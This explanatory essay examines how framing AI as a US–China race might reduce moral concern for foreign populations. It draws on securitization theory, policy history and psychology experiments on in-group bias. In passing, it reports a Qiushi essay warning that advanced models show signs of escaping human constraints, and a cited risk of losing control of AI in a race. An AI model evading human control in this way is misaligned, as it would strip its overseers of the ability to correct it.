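# The US–China AI contest and moral concern for foreign populations

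## What is the worry about the AI contest and concern for foreigners?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and both governments treat the technology as a source of national power. The White House, on its site *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Chinese leaders have their own version of this language. Zeng (2021) argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* that the central government was turning AI into a security matter to mobilize local officials, companies, intellectuals and the public. This way of talking, called race framing, describes AI development as a contest that one state will win.

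The worry is that talk of an AI contest could lead people from distrusting a foreign government to caring less about foreigners. Suppose an American hears for several years, from politicians and company heads, that national survival depends on beating China in AI. She may come to distrust only the Chinese government. Or she may also start to think worse of Chinese people, not mind when a university rejects an applicant for holding a Chinese passport, and stop asking how an American chip rule affects a factory worker in Malaysia. Someone in Shanghai could change in the same way toward Americans. This matters because people the public no longer cares about are easier to exclude by law or harm by force.

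### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

Scholars of international relations use the word securitization for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures it would otherwise reject. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version of the idea in *Security* (1998). They built on the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that people do more with some sentences than describe the world. A couple who say "I do" at a wedding, for example, are getting married. In their view, official talk of security works in a similar way. In an earlier chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver wrote that a state representative who uses the word "security" "claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to stop the danger.

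The theory has four parts: a speaker, something the speaker says is in danger, an audience, and exceptional measures. For example, in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), MeriTalk reported. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental task. The commission was the speaker. Speakers are usually officials or other people of standing, whose warnings carry weight before anyone has checked them. The audience was Congress, which could accept or reject the proposal. The exceptional measure was a crash programme modelled on the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, which would go far beyond ordinary research grants.

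It is harder to tell what the commission thought was in danger. In the theory it can be anything with a claim to survive, such as a state, an economy, a national identity or an ecosystem. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover", which makes a lead the thing in danger. Countries often lose leads and survive, so the argument is about survival only if the audience takes losing the lead to mean losing the country. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the case against regulating AI, traces the problem to this step, arguing that once policymakers treat AI leadership and national security as the same thing, questions with several reasonable answers turn into "binary questions of national survival".

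A request like the commission's is, on its own, only a securitizing move. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a guide to the theory, uses "securitization" only for cases where the relevant audience agrees that the threat is existential and that the measures are necessary. Accounts differ on how much the audience's consent matters. In his early chapter, Wæver wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so". The 1998 book describes two steps, in which a speaker argues that a threat is urgent and a "significant audience" then accepts the argument. *WMD, WMD, WMD* points out that this makes securitization less like promising, which takes effect when the words are spoken, and more like persuading, which takes effect only if the listener is convinced. Buzan and Wæver's 2003 definition, quoted in Stritzel (2007), refers to an understanding shared across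 a whole political community.

If officials can securitize an issue by themselves, a Chinese student can lose her visa without any change in public opinion, and opinion surveys would not detect what had happened. If officials have to persuade the wider community, its attitudes help determine whether they succeed. In practice, one threat appeal may reach several audiences. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists the public, Congress, foreign partners and adversaries among the targets of American threat appeals, and a warning meant to persuade Congress to fund computing will also reach voters, Chinese Americans and readers in Beijing.

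The threat may still be real. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory* makes clear that scholars who say European governments securitized the Islamic State group do not dispute that the group exists or that it attacked people. Likewise, China might well gain a dangerous advantage from AI. Some exceptional measures could then be right, but the talk that won support for them could still harm people who had no part in the danger. According to Critical Legal Thinking, mainstream security scholars think securitization theory understates threats, and others hold that some issues, including climate change, deserve emergency treatment. Wæver himself prefers desecuritization, moving an issue from emergency treatment back to ordinary politics.

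Not every alarming statement about AI targets foreigners. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) distinguishes threat framing from risk framing. A speaker who uses threat framing names an adversary and asks for exceptional measures, such as secrecy. A speaker who uses risk framing describes conditions that could lead to harm, often with no clear enemy, and asks for precautions such as safety margins. For example, an official who warns that a powerful model could go wrong in anyone's hands may frighten the public without giving them anyone to hate. If the aim is to protect humanity as a whole, that includes Chinese people. The worry about foreigners therefore applies mainly to threat framing that names a foreign rival.

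### Counting foreigners' losses

A moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society counts for their own sake. If a company treats its foreign customers well because it wants their money, that does not put them inside its circle. When people say the circle is narrowing or widening, they often treat several different changes as one, and a small example can show the differences.

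National partiality means giving compatriots' interests more weight than foreigners' while still counting both. For example, someone who gives a foreigner's job half the weight of a compatriot's would approve a policy that creates 10 jobs at home and destroys 10 equally good jobs abroad, because they weigh 10 against 5. Someone who counts everyone equally would see no net gain. If the policy destroyed 1,000 jobs abroad, even the partial person would reject it, because they would weigh 10 against 500. Many philosophers defend some version of national partiality, much as they defend parents who put their own children first.

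Moral exclusion means giving some people's interests no weight, or treating them as outside the rules of fairness. Suppose a policy gains 10 jobs at home but loses jobs abroad. Someone who gives foreign jobs no weight approves whether the foreign loss is 10 jobs, 1,000 or a million. Someone who gives a foreign job one two-hundredth of the weight of a home job also approves at 1,000, and refuses only when the loss passes 2,000, the point at which it outweighs the 10 jobs gained. One approval therefore cannot distinguish extreme partiality from exclusion, so a researcher has to keep raising the number of foreign jobs lost and see whether the answer ever changes. Fairness needs a separate test, such as whether the government may get the 10 jobs by cheating a foreign supplier of payment. A partial person can want the jobs badly and still think the government must pay, while an excluder would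 think it owes the supplier nothing.

Dehumanization means regarding members of a group as less than fully human. The jobs case cannot reveal it, because that case concerns how many foreign workers' jobs someone would trade away, not how he sees the workers. He may accept that workers abroad love their children and worry about rent just as he does, yet still believe their losses are not his government's concern, which excludes them without dehumanizing them. His neighbour may see the same workers as simple or childlike and still give generously to a charity for them. Dehumanization is an obvious way for people to come to exclude foreigners, but its absence does not show that they still give foreigners moral weight.

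In the jobs case, a person approves of a policy when the gain at home exceeds the loss abroad multiplied by the weight she gives it. Framing AI as a race for national survival can change her answer by raising the gain she expects, without changing that weight. If the woman who counts a foreign job as half a domestic one comes to believe that the policy also saves her country from domination, she may accept the loss of 1,000 jobs abroad, or 100,000, without caring any less about foreigners. She has changed her mind about the facts, perhaps wrongly. Support for a tough policy on China is therefore poor evidence, taken alone, that anyone's moral circle has shrunk. Better evidence would come from questions unrelated to AI and national security, such as whether she would still give to earthquake victims in Sichuan, or want a fair hearing for a Chinese neighbour whom a shop accuses of theft.

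### From race talk to exclusion

The worry is that framing AI as a race between the US and China makes people feel threatened, which lowers their regard for the rival's people. That hostility could then spread to minorities at home, and concern for people in third countries could shrink as well. Eventually, law or force could shut some of these people out. No known study follows the same population through all of these steps, so each step needs its own evidence, and any one could fail even if the others hold.

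The easiest part to test is probably whether race framing makes people feel threatened. Researchers can randomly assign readers to see the same AI news written as a contest with China or as an ordinary industry story, then ask how threatened they feel. If readers of the contest version feel clearly more threatened, that would support the link. Finding no difference would be weak evidence against it, because readers who have heard about the race for years may already feel threatened whichever version they read. Stronger evidence against it would be if the contest version left readers excited or bored.

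Testing whether feeling threatened by China lowers people's regard for Chinese people requires separate questions about the government and the population. Rousseau, quoted by Wæver, wrote that individuals in war are "enemies only by accident", as soldiers, and many people may be able to keep to that distinction. The language they hear could make this easier or harder. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee warned about the Chinese Communist Party and developers who "answer to Beijing". Quaggin (2026), in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race*, reported that American officials cast China itself as the villain. The worry holds if readers who feel threatened rate both the government and Chinese people lower and become less willing to help the earthquake victims, but it fails at this step if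 only their rating of the government drops. A survey that only found a correlation between fear of China and dislike of Chinese people would be weak evidence, since people who already dislike the Chinese may be quicker to believe in a race.

The effect also shrinks at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that framing AI as a race made 20 in every 100 listeners feel threatened who otherwise would not, and that one in five of those then thought worse of Chinese people. That would change the opinions of 4 listeners in 100, which many surveys would fail to detect, though among American adults it would still be about ten million people.

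Spillover is the spread of hostility from a foreign government to its citizens, or to people elsewhere who share their ancestry. An American whose grandparents left Guangdong has no more say in Chinese AI policy than her neighbors do. If strangers and employers treat her worse as tension over AI rises, but treat Polish Americans the same as before, that supports a link between the AI contest and the hostility. Hostility that instead tracks a trade dispute or an epidemic has some other source. Abuse of Korean or Vietnamese Americans would show that the abusers were going by appearance, with no real idea of who the rival is.

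The contest could reduce concern for people in third countries without creating hostility toward them. Kenyans or Malaysians might come to matter only as customers to win from the other side. It would be evidence of this if people who heard AI development described as a race then supported less disaster aid or fewer visas for countries with no part in the contest. Support could also rise, since the rivals have reasons to court these countries. However, aid that a government gives only to win an ally does not extend anyone's moral concern, so researchers would have to test whether support for it lasts once the strategic benefit is gone.

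Legal exclusion shows first in the wording of a rule. A ban on exporting chips restricts goods and a ban on stealing model weights restricts conduct, but a ban on students of one nationality restricts people regardless of what they have done. The case that talk of an AI race leads to nationality rules is stronger if officials adopt them after the talk begins and defend them by citing the contest, and weaker if the rules are older than the talk or fall just as hard on countries outside the rivalry. For the use of force, comparable evidence would be leaders who cite the contest to justify attacks, and a public that stops objecting to foreign civilian deaths it would once have condemned.

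Even a clear case of exclusion would not show whether public hostility helped cause it. If Wæver's early version is right and elites can make something a security issue by declaring it one, officials may go from describing AI as a race to banning visas without any change in public feeling. A law can also cause hostility, because treating Chinese researchers as suspects gives the public a reason to suspect them. Distinguishing these possibilities requires dated evidence on both laws and attitudes, ideally going back to before the talk of an AI race began.

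## Who presents AI as a contest between states, and on what grounds?

American fear of losing an AI contest to China dates from 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history based on its author's research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces the idea from that point. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

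Companies soon also used the contest to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The phrase "AI cold war" appeared in a Wired headline that October, according to *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of 62 academic publications. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, told Congress that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

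By January 2025 both Republicans and Democrats were describing AI as a contest with China. On the 20th, the day Donald Trump took office, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that competed with American ones while using far less computing power than people had thought necessary. The next day Alexandr Wang, head of the Pentagon contractor Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts that within days Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite launch in 1957 that convinced many Americans they were falling behind. Palantir's chief technology officer went further, telling Wall Street analysts on a call that "we are at war with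 China". *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense* (Povolny, 2025) took his remark as a sign of where the debate was heading.

US officials have continued to describe AI as a race even after reversing the policy that the race was supposed to justify. Biden's officials feared that China might reach AGI first, so they tried to stop it from getting advanced chips. David Sacks, who led AI policy in Trump's White House, argued that it was better for Chinese systems to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Both administrations called their policy the way to win. By September 2026 Trump was proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although he and Xi Jinping were discussing AI with each other.

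The AI industry has paid to spread the message beyond Washington. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In May 2026 Wired reported that the fund's non-profit arm, Build American AI, was paying social media influencers. Semafor's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* reports that their videos cast China as a technological threat. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the campaign encouraged influencers to connect Chinese progress with risks to jobs, data privacy and national security. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the industry, complained in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network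 Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) that the advertising was undisclosed and courted "left-of-center" influencers. If so, the campaign was trying to persuade people whom hawkish politicians do not usually reach that China threatened their own jobs and data.

Many of those who present AI as a contest between states gain from being believed. Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion while it was pressing for more military AI. Critics of this view have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and lists that funder among the groups that shaped Biden's chip policy. People with a stake can still be right, so their arguments should be judged separately from their motives.

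### What would count as winning

An article in Lawfare argues that the AI race has no obvious finish line, and that the race metaphor turns marginal benefits into imperatives. People who use the metaphor have at least three different contests in mind, which could affect concern for foreigners in different ways.

Some people who describe AI as a race between states mean an economic race. For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Losing would mean fewer sales and jobs for the United States and less influence over technical standards. This view does not depend on AGI being close, and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. An American who sees the race in economic terms may think a Chinese engineer is competing with her for income, but she has little reason to want emergency powers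 used against him.

Others mean a contest between political systems. In its 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI hoped that "American-led AI built on democratic principles" would prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). In this framing, the opponent is a government whose first victims are the people it rules. Someone could want Beijing to lose because she cares about people in Xinjiang. But the same framing could also make her hostile to Chinese people, if she came to think that they share their government's values and keep those values when they move abroad.

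A much bigger claim is that the contest is a fight for survival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that "the free world's very survival is at stake". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief behind this the dominance doctrine, which holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to overpower everyone else. As in the jobs example, such stakes can outweigh large foreign losses even if people care about foreigners as much as before.

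Speakers often mix these versions of the race framing. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the OpenAI submission, in which the company used the contest with autocracy to argue for data centres, government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules. We may therefore learn little about the other versions from an experiment that tests one.

### Rivals and risks in official language

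How much official language names an enemy depends heavily on who is writing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells took 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organizations and the press, and labelled passages with 30 codes such as "adversary", "regulation" and "militarization". A report by the National Security Commission on AI referred to China 696 times. Militarization made up 10.67% of its coded passages and regulation 3.34%. In Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up 1.60% and regulation 20.32%.

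The difference may come from each body's job, since a security commission exists to look for threats. It may also come from party politics, because most of the threat-based documents dated from Trump's first term, though the researchers call that pattern inconclusive. They chose the texts for their authority and relevance, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how common threat language is across American government.

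Most of the technical organizations' statements in the sample, though not Aschenbrenner's essay, named no foreign enemy and presented AI as a danger to humanity. Scholars call this macrosecuritization, meaning securitization on behalf of a group larger than any one state. Similar language has now appeared close to the centre of power in Beijing. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which presented AI itself as the threat. It warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, could threaten human survival.

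Rules for AI products also contain little about rivals. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) mapped official texts from the United States, the European Union and China, dated 2023 to 2025. They used software to link terms that appeared within 15 words of each other more often than their overall frequency would predict, then ranked the terms by number of links. "Risk" ranked first in the American network, "high risk" in the European one, and *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security, in the Chinese one. The terms most closely tied to safety were robustness and reliability in the American texts, health in the European ones, and stability in the Chinese ones. None of the highest-ranking terms in any network named a foreign country.

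This does not show that governments have lost interest in the contest, because the sample consists largely of laws, orders and governance plans, where one would expect compliance procedures, and it would miss a president's speech or a paid video. A government can describe AI as a race in one document and regulate it as an ordinary product in another. The word *anquan* also complicates the reading, because an American who reads a Chinese document about AI "security" may see a military aim where the drafters meant product safety, or the reverse.

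China has nevertheless made AI a security issue for its own reasons. Zeng traced this to old anxieties about technological weakness and to the government's need to protect its rule, with great-power tension adding to both. He also thought that treating AI as a security issue could backfire by making the industry more inward-looking and nationalistic. According to *ChatGPT as a security threat*, Beijing worried when ChatGPT appeared about falling behind and about threats to its ideology, and responded by regulating generative AI while building up Chinese capability. DeepSeek's success then alarmed Washington. Chinese officials, however, reject the American vocabulary and accuse the United States of a "cold war mentality". The state newspaper Global Times made the same complaint in *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025).

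It is less clear whether ordinary people accept the two governments' story of a national struggle. Liu and Widder compared what US officials, Chinese state media and users of two online forums wrote about DeepSeek and the Nvidia chips behind it. These were H800s, which Nvidia had weakened so that it could legally sell them in China. American officials treated the chips as evidence of leaks in the export controls, while the state news site Xinhuanet treated them as evidence that the blockade had failed. On Reddit, people mostly discussed Nvidia's share price. Users of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software. People who discuss chips online are unusually well informed, so the general public may be easier to persuade.

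### The defenders' case

The strongest argument for treating AI as a contest is that a small lead could become a very large one. AI systems already do much of the engineering work at AI companies. If one country's systems become able to do research ten times as fast as before, and its rival's systems reach that point three months later, the rival will by then be thirty months behind at the old pace of progress. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued similarly that democracies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one, and warned that China could surpass them economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first.

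Such a lead is dangerous because of AI's military uses. Amadori and colleagues list the weapons that defenders of this view expect: new biological agents, coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks able to disable an enemy's forces, and missile defences good enough to make its nuclear deterrent useless. China's armed forces are already preparing for what they call "intelligentized warfare", and Chinese military experts describe AI as a focal point of competition between major powers, according to He and Heeks. Their review also cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who warned in 2018 that the United States could take its superiority for granted, as Britain's Royal Navy did when aircraft carriers arrived.

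Espionage makes a lead harder to keep. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can be copied like any other file, so a thief can get the result of an enormous investment for almost nothing. Vice President JD Vance said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that authoritarian regimes had "stolen and used AI" to strengthen their armies, spy services and surveillance. The FBI has named Chinese hacking and spying with AI as the greatest security threat of the new technological cold war.

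Another argument for treating AI as a contest concerns who would rule afterwards. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* that surveillance by AI "might enable an unshakable totalitarian regime". Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and officials who might refuse to obey, and a government with sufficiently capable machines would need far fewer of them. If that government were China's, Chinese citizens would suffer first and perhaps longest, so this part of the case depends on caring about foreigners.

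Defenders also say that a lead makes AI safer. Aschenbrenner argued that a country well ahead of its rivals could "cash in" part of its lead by slowing down to make sure that its systems do what people want, whereas a country level with its rival would fall behind if it slowed down. He proposed that, once victory was certain, the United States offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if it accepted limits on dangerous AI. Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would give other countries access to AI's benefits if they joined and confront them with superior force if they did not. Chinese people would keep some moral weight under either plan, but they would have little say in the terms.

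### Is China racing?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that the plan could bring about the disasters it is meant to prevent. The United States might lose the race, the race might lead to war, or humanity might lose control of AI. They accept that permanent totalitarian rule is a reasonable fear, but point out that a monopoly on superintelligence could also produce a dictator in Washington. Aschenbrenner's deal assumes that China would let itself be overtaken without attacking first. It also assumes that the winner would use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration intends to do so. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself warned that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

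Their other objection is that the race is partly an American invention. They quote Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese drive for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer sets out the evidence. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government mentions AGI but promises only to "explore development paths". It has not gathered the country's computing power into a single project, as a serious state attempt at AGI would probably require. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body to act in the physical world, so they doubt that building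 ever larger language models will achieve it.

If China is not racing yet, treating it as a racer could make it start. Liu and Widder describe how claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, and how people then cite the results as proof of the race. American controls led Nvidia to make the weaker H800, a Chinese company did well with it, and the company's success became an argument for stricter controls. An analysis from Harvard Kennedy School reports that Chinese suppliers had less than 10% of their home market for AI chips before the 2022 controls and nearly 50% three years later. It argues that the controls created an acute "sense of urgency" in China. Race talk contributed indirectly here, by helping to justify the controls, but it can also have a more direct effect. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that Washington's published aim of global dominance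 made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

Defenders of the contest framing have a good answer to part of this criticism. In 2017, China set out to become the world leader in AI, and Zeng's work shows that its leaders had domestic reasons to treat the technology as a security matter. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a policy that has swung between control and growth as Beijing's view of its own technological strength and economy changed. This suggests a government that watches its competitors closely. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. Chinese systems are also close behind American ones. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites figures showing that the performance gap shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. A country that close could start racing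 soon after deciding to, though the speed at which the gap closed also suggests that leads are hard to keep.

Public documents could miss a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues allow for this by saying that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public". The Qiushi essay shows that the idea of superintelligence has reached the Party's theorists. They present it as a danger, but a government that believes in an intelligence explosion might also want to control one.

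On balance, the two governments have been competing for AI capability for years, but there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence. American officials who present such a race as established fact claim more than they have shown. The United States could stop describing the contest as a matter of survival with little harm to its security if these officials are wrong. But if they are right, anyone who wants to preserve concern for Chinese people will have to do so while the rivalry continues.

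### Old fears of Asia

Kerry McInerney, a Cambridge researcher, argues that the framing is racialized, which she considers a deeper problem than exaggeration. She says it draws on old Western ideas about Asian people even when the speaker mentions only technology. *Yellow Techno-Peril*, her 2024 article in Big Data & Society, identifies two sources for these ideas. One is the political scientist Samuel Huntington's "clash of civilizations" theory, which held that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between cultures. The other is the "Yellow Peril", the fear that Asian people would overrun the West, together with its modern descendant, techno-Orientalism, which imagines Asia as technologically advanced but inhuman.

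McInerney's earlier essay, *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, explains why the first of these matters. Governments can settle a dispute over territory or trade, but Huntington wrote that in a clash of civilizations the question is "what are you?", and that nobody can change the answer. The National Security Commission on AI called the AI competition "a values competition", which in McInerney's reading makes conflict with China look both inevitable and just. Under this framing, a Chinese student in Ohio who disowns her government's policies still belongs to the opposing civilization.

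The Yellow Peril also dehumanizes Chinese people as workers. Colonial employers described Chinese labourers as insensitive and suited to mechanical work, and McInerney finds the same image in modern descriptions of China as a "human factory" with a vast, obedient workforce. Someone who pictures Chinese engineers this way may fear their output and give no thought to their working hours. McInerney condemns the Chinese state's persecution of the Uyghurs, but she objects to language that merges the state, the people and the civilization, because criticism of one then becomes criticism of all three.

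A 2026 dispute in Washington shows how hard it can be to tell when this has happened. Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI risk with two Chinese scientists, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials". Scientists in China often advise the government, so the description may have been fair. The description would fit McInerney's account if the critics would have applied it to any scientist from China, whatever posts he held.

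Some of the language McInerney criticizes does try to distinguish the state from the people. OpenAI's submission referred to the Communist Party, and Vance referred to authoritarian regimes. McInerney interprets texts in the light of history, which can show that old images are available to speakers and appear in what they write. This method doesn't measure how many readers notice those images, or whether those readers then think less of Chinese people. Researchers could test this by showing some people a story about an AI race with China and others the same story with Russia as the rival, then asking both groups about Chinese and Russian immigrants. If the China story worsened attitudes toward Chinese immigrants more than the Russia story worsened attitudes toward Russian immigrants, the result would support her account.

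## Does competition alone make people value foreigners less?

McInerney's account depends on who the rival is. A simpler possibility is that people care less about any group they compete with, so Americans would care less about Norwegians if Norway were the other leader in AI. In that case, the contest would make Americans care less about Chinese people even if officials always said "the Chinese Communist Party" and never "the Chinese".

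### Rivalry, threat and loyalty

Realistic group conflict theory, the best-known theory of this kind, holds that groups become hostile when they want the same thing and only one can have it. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif tested it in 1954 on 22 boys at a summer camp in Oklahoma. The boys were strangers from similar homes, so they had no old grudges. Sherif divided them into two groups, which named themselves the Eagles and the Rattlers, and had them compete in tournaments for prizes. The groups soon burned each other's flags and raided each other's cabins. The hostility eased after he gave them tasks that needed both groups, such as restoring the camp's water supply. If Sherif was right, race framing does harm by persuading people that the United States and China want a prize they cannot share.

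The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell put more weight on danger. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they argue that people evolved to extend concern to strangers or withhold it depending on conditions. People withhold concern when they see signs that outsiders bring violence or disease, and can extend it more widely when they feel safe. Similarly, a water flea grows a protective helmet only if the water around it carries chemical traces of predators. People can also respond to false signs, so a politician who convinces a safe population that foreigners endanger it may still make it less concerned about them. On this account, talk of national survival should reduce concern for foreigners more than talk of market share does, even if both kinds of contest have only one winner.

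Some evidence suggests that fear can reduce empathy even without a contest. *The Impact of Incidental Fear on Empathy Towards In-Group and Out-Group Pain* describes an experiment in which Chinese participants felt less empathy for people of another race who were in pain after looking at unpleasant pictures of animals. A second experiment found the same effect with students from another school. The pictures had nothing to do with race or schools. This complicates the distinction between threat framing and risk framing, because a warning about AI that names no enemy could still make frightened listeners care less about outsiders. But the fear in these experiments was brief, and the drop in empathy may not last.

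Other psychologists doubt that loyalty and hostility go together. The sociologist William Graham Sumner wrote in 1906 that loyalty to one's own group and hatred of outsiders "all grow together". Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, collected evidence against this claim. She and Donald Campbell had studied 30 ethnic groups in East Africa, almost all of which rated themselves above their neighbours for qualities such as honesty and friendliness. Yet the groups with the highest opinion of themselves kept no more distance from outsiders than the others. In laboratory studies, people who share out benefits favour their own group, but the favouritism nearly disappears when they share out burdens. People may therefore deny foreigners a benefit and still be reluctant to hurt them.

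Brewer accepts that threat can link loyalty to one's own group with hostility toward outsiders. She cites a South African study in which Black participants who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes toward Afrikaners, the white group they saw themselves in conflict with. Stronger identification was not associated with worse attitudes toward English-speaking whites or whites in general. In a later review, Cikara (2015) agrees that love of one's own group is not enough to start a conflict, which is why people are indifferent to most outside groups. So an American can be strongly patriotic without thinking worse of Chinese people, unless she also comes to see them as competitors or a danger.

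Brewer is less hopeful than Sherif that shared problems bring groups together. Groups that need each other's help but do not trust each other may fear exploitation. If they already feel contempt or fear, a common threat may lead them to blame each other. If she is right, telling Americans and Chinese that AI endangers them both could worsen relations between them.

### American and Iraqi lives

Felicia Pratto and Demis Glasford used the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan to test whether competition changes how much people value foreign lives. UConn's *Prejudice & the Moral Scope of Concern* summarizes their 2008 experiments and earlier work on American and British participants. Some participants chose between a certain outcome and a gamble in a decision that affected only one nation. For example, one plan might save 200 people for certain, while another had a one-in-three chance of saving 600.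 Most people take the certain option when the choice is about saving lives, and gamble when it is about losing them. The participants did this for Iraqis as well as for their compatriots.

Other participants faced choices that set the two nations against each other, such as certain Iraqi deaths against uncertain deaths on their own side. Most chose the Iraqi deaths, even though the Iraqis were civilians and the others were soldiers. They treated the lives of an allied nation much like those of their own. Pratto and Glasford concluded that Americans valued Iraqi and American lives equally when the two nations' outcomes did not compete, and valued American lives more when they did.

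Choices about a single nation don't prove that participants valued the lives equally, though. Someone who gives an Iraqi life a tenth of the weight of an American one would still have a reason to choose the plan that saves 200 Iraqis for certain, because the lower weight applies equally to both plans. Her choice shows that Iraqi lives matter to her, but not how much. The weight affects her decision only when she has to choose between Iraqi and American lives. Competition may therefore have lowered the value that participants gave to Iraqis, or it may have exposed a preference they already had. Even if it only exposed a preference, race framing could still harm foreigners by persuading people that more decisions require them to choose a side.

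Another set of experiments is harder to explain as ordinary partiality. Participants weighed a number of lives against a material loss or gain, such as a change in unemployment or the price of fuel. The number mattered a great deal when the lives were those of their compatriots, and people accepted material losses to prevent more deaths, but it made little difference when the lives were those of the enemy. Pratto and Glasford called this "ethnocentric indifference to magnitude".

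As with foreign jobs, even someone who gives Iraqi lives very little weight should respond as the number of lives grows, so an answer that hardly changes suggests something close to moral exclusion rather than a low weight. People's general difficulty with large numbers can't fully explain the result either, since participants paid attention to the numbers when their own side's lives were at stake.

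But these experiments involved a war, not just competition. The United States and Britain had invaded Iraq, and many people believe a country at war owes special protection to its own soldiers. The participants who refused to put their own side first were also the most opposed to the war, so some answers may have reflected participants' views of the war more than their views of Iraqis. An AI contest without fighting might have a much weaker effect.

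### How many foreign jobs for one at home?

Research on trade and jobs can test the effect of competition when no enemy is involved. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) found that Americans prefer the trade policy that is best for Americans over the one with the largest total gain. In *How Much is One American Worth?*, Mutz and Lee (2020) compared Americans with Canadians. They expected Americans to favour their own country more, because surveys find that Americans are more enthusiastic about competition.

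In a draft of the article, Mutz and Lee report that 2,350 Americans took part in December 2013 and 2,000 Canadians in May 2016. Each person read about one trade policy and rated it from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). Some read that their own country would lose jobs and a trading partner would gain jobs, some read the reverse, and others read that both would gain. They also varied the ratio of jobs gained or lost in the two countries from 1:1 to 1:1,000. At one extreme, a participant might read that for each person at home who lost a job, 1,000 people abroad would gain one.

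Comparing the two policies that had a winner and a loser measures national partiality, because an impartial person wouldn't care which country gained when the numbers were equal. Both Americans and Canadians preferred their own country to win, and the preference was significantly stronger among Americans.

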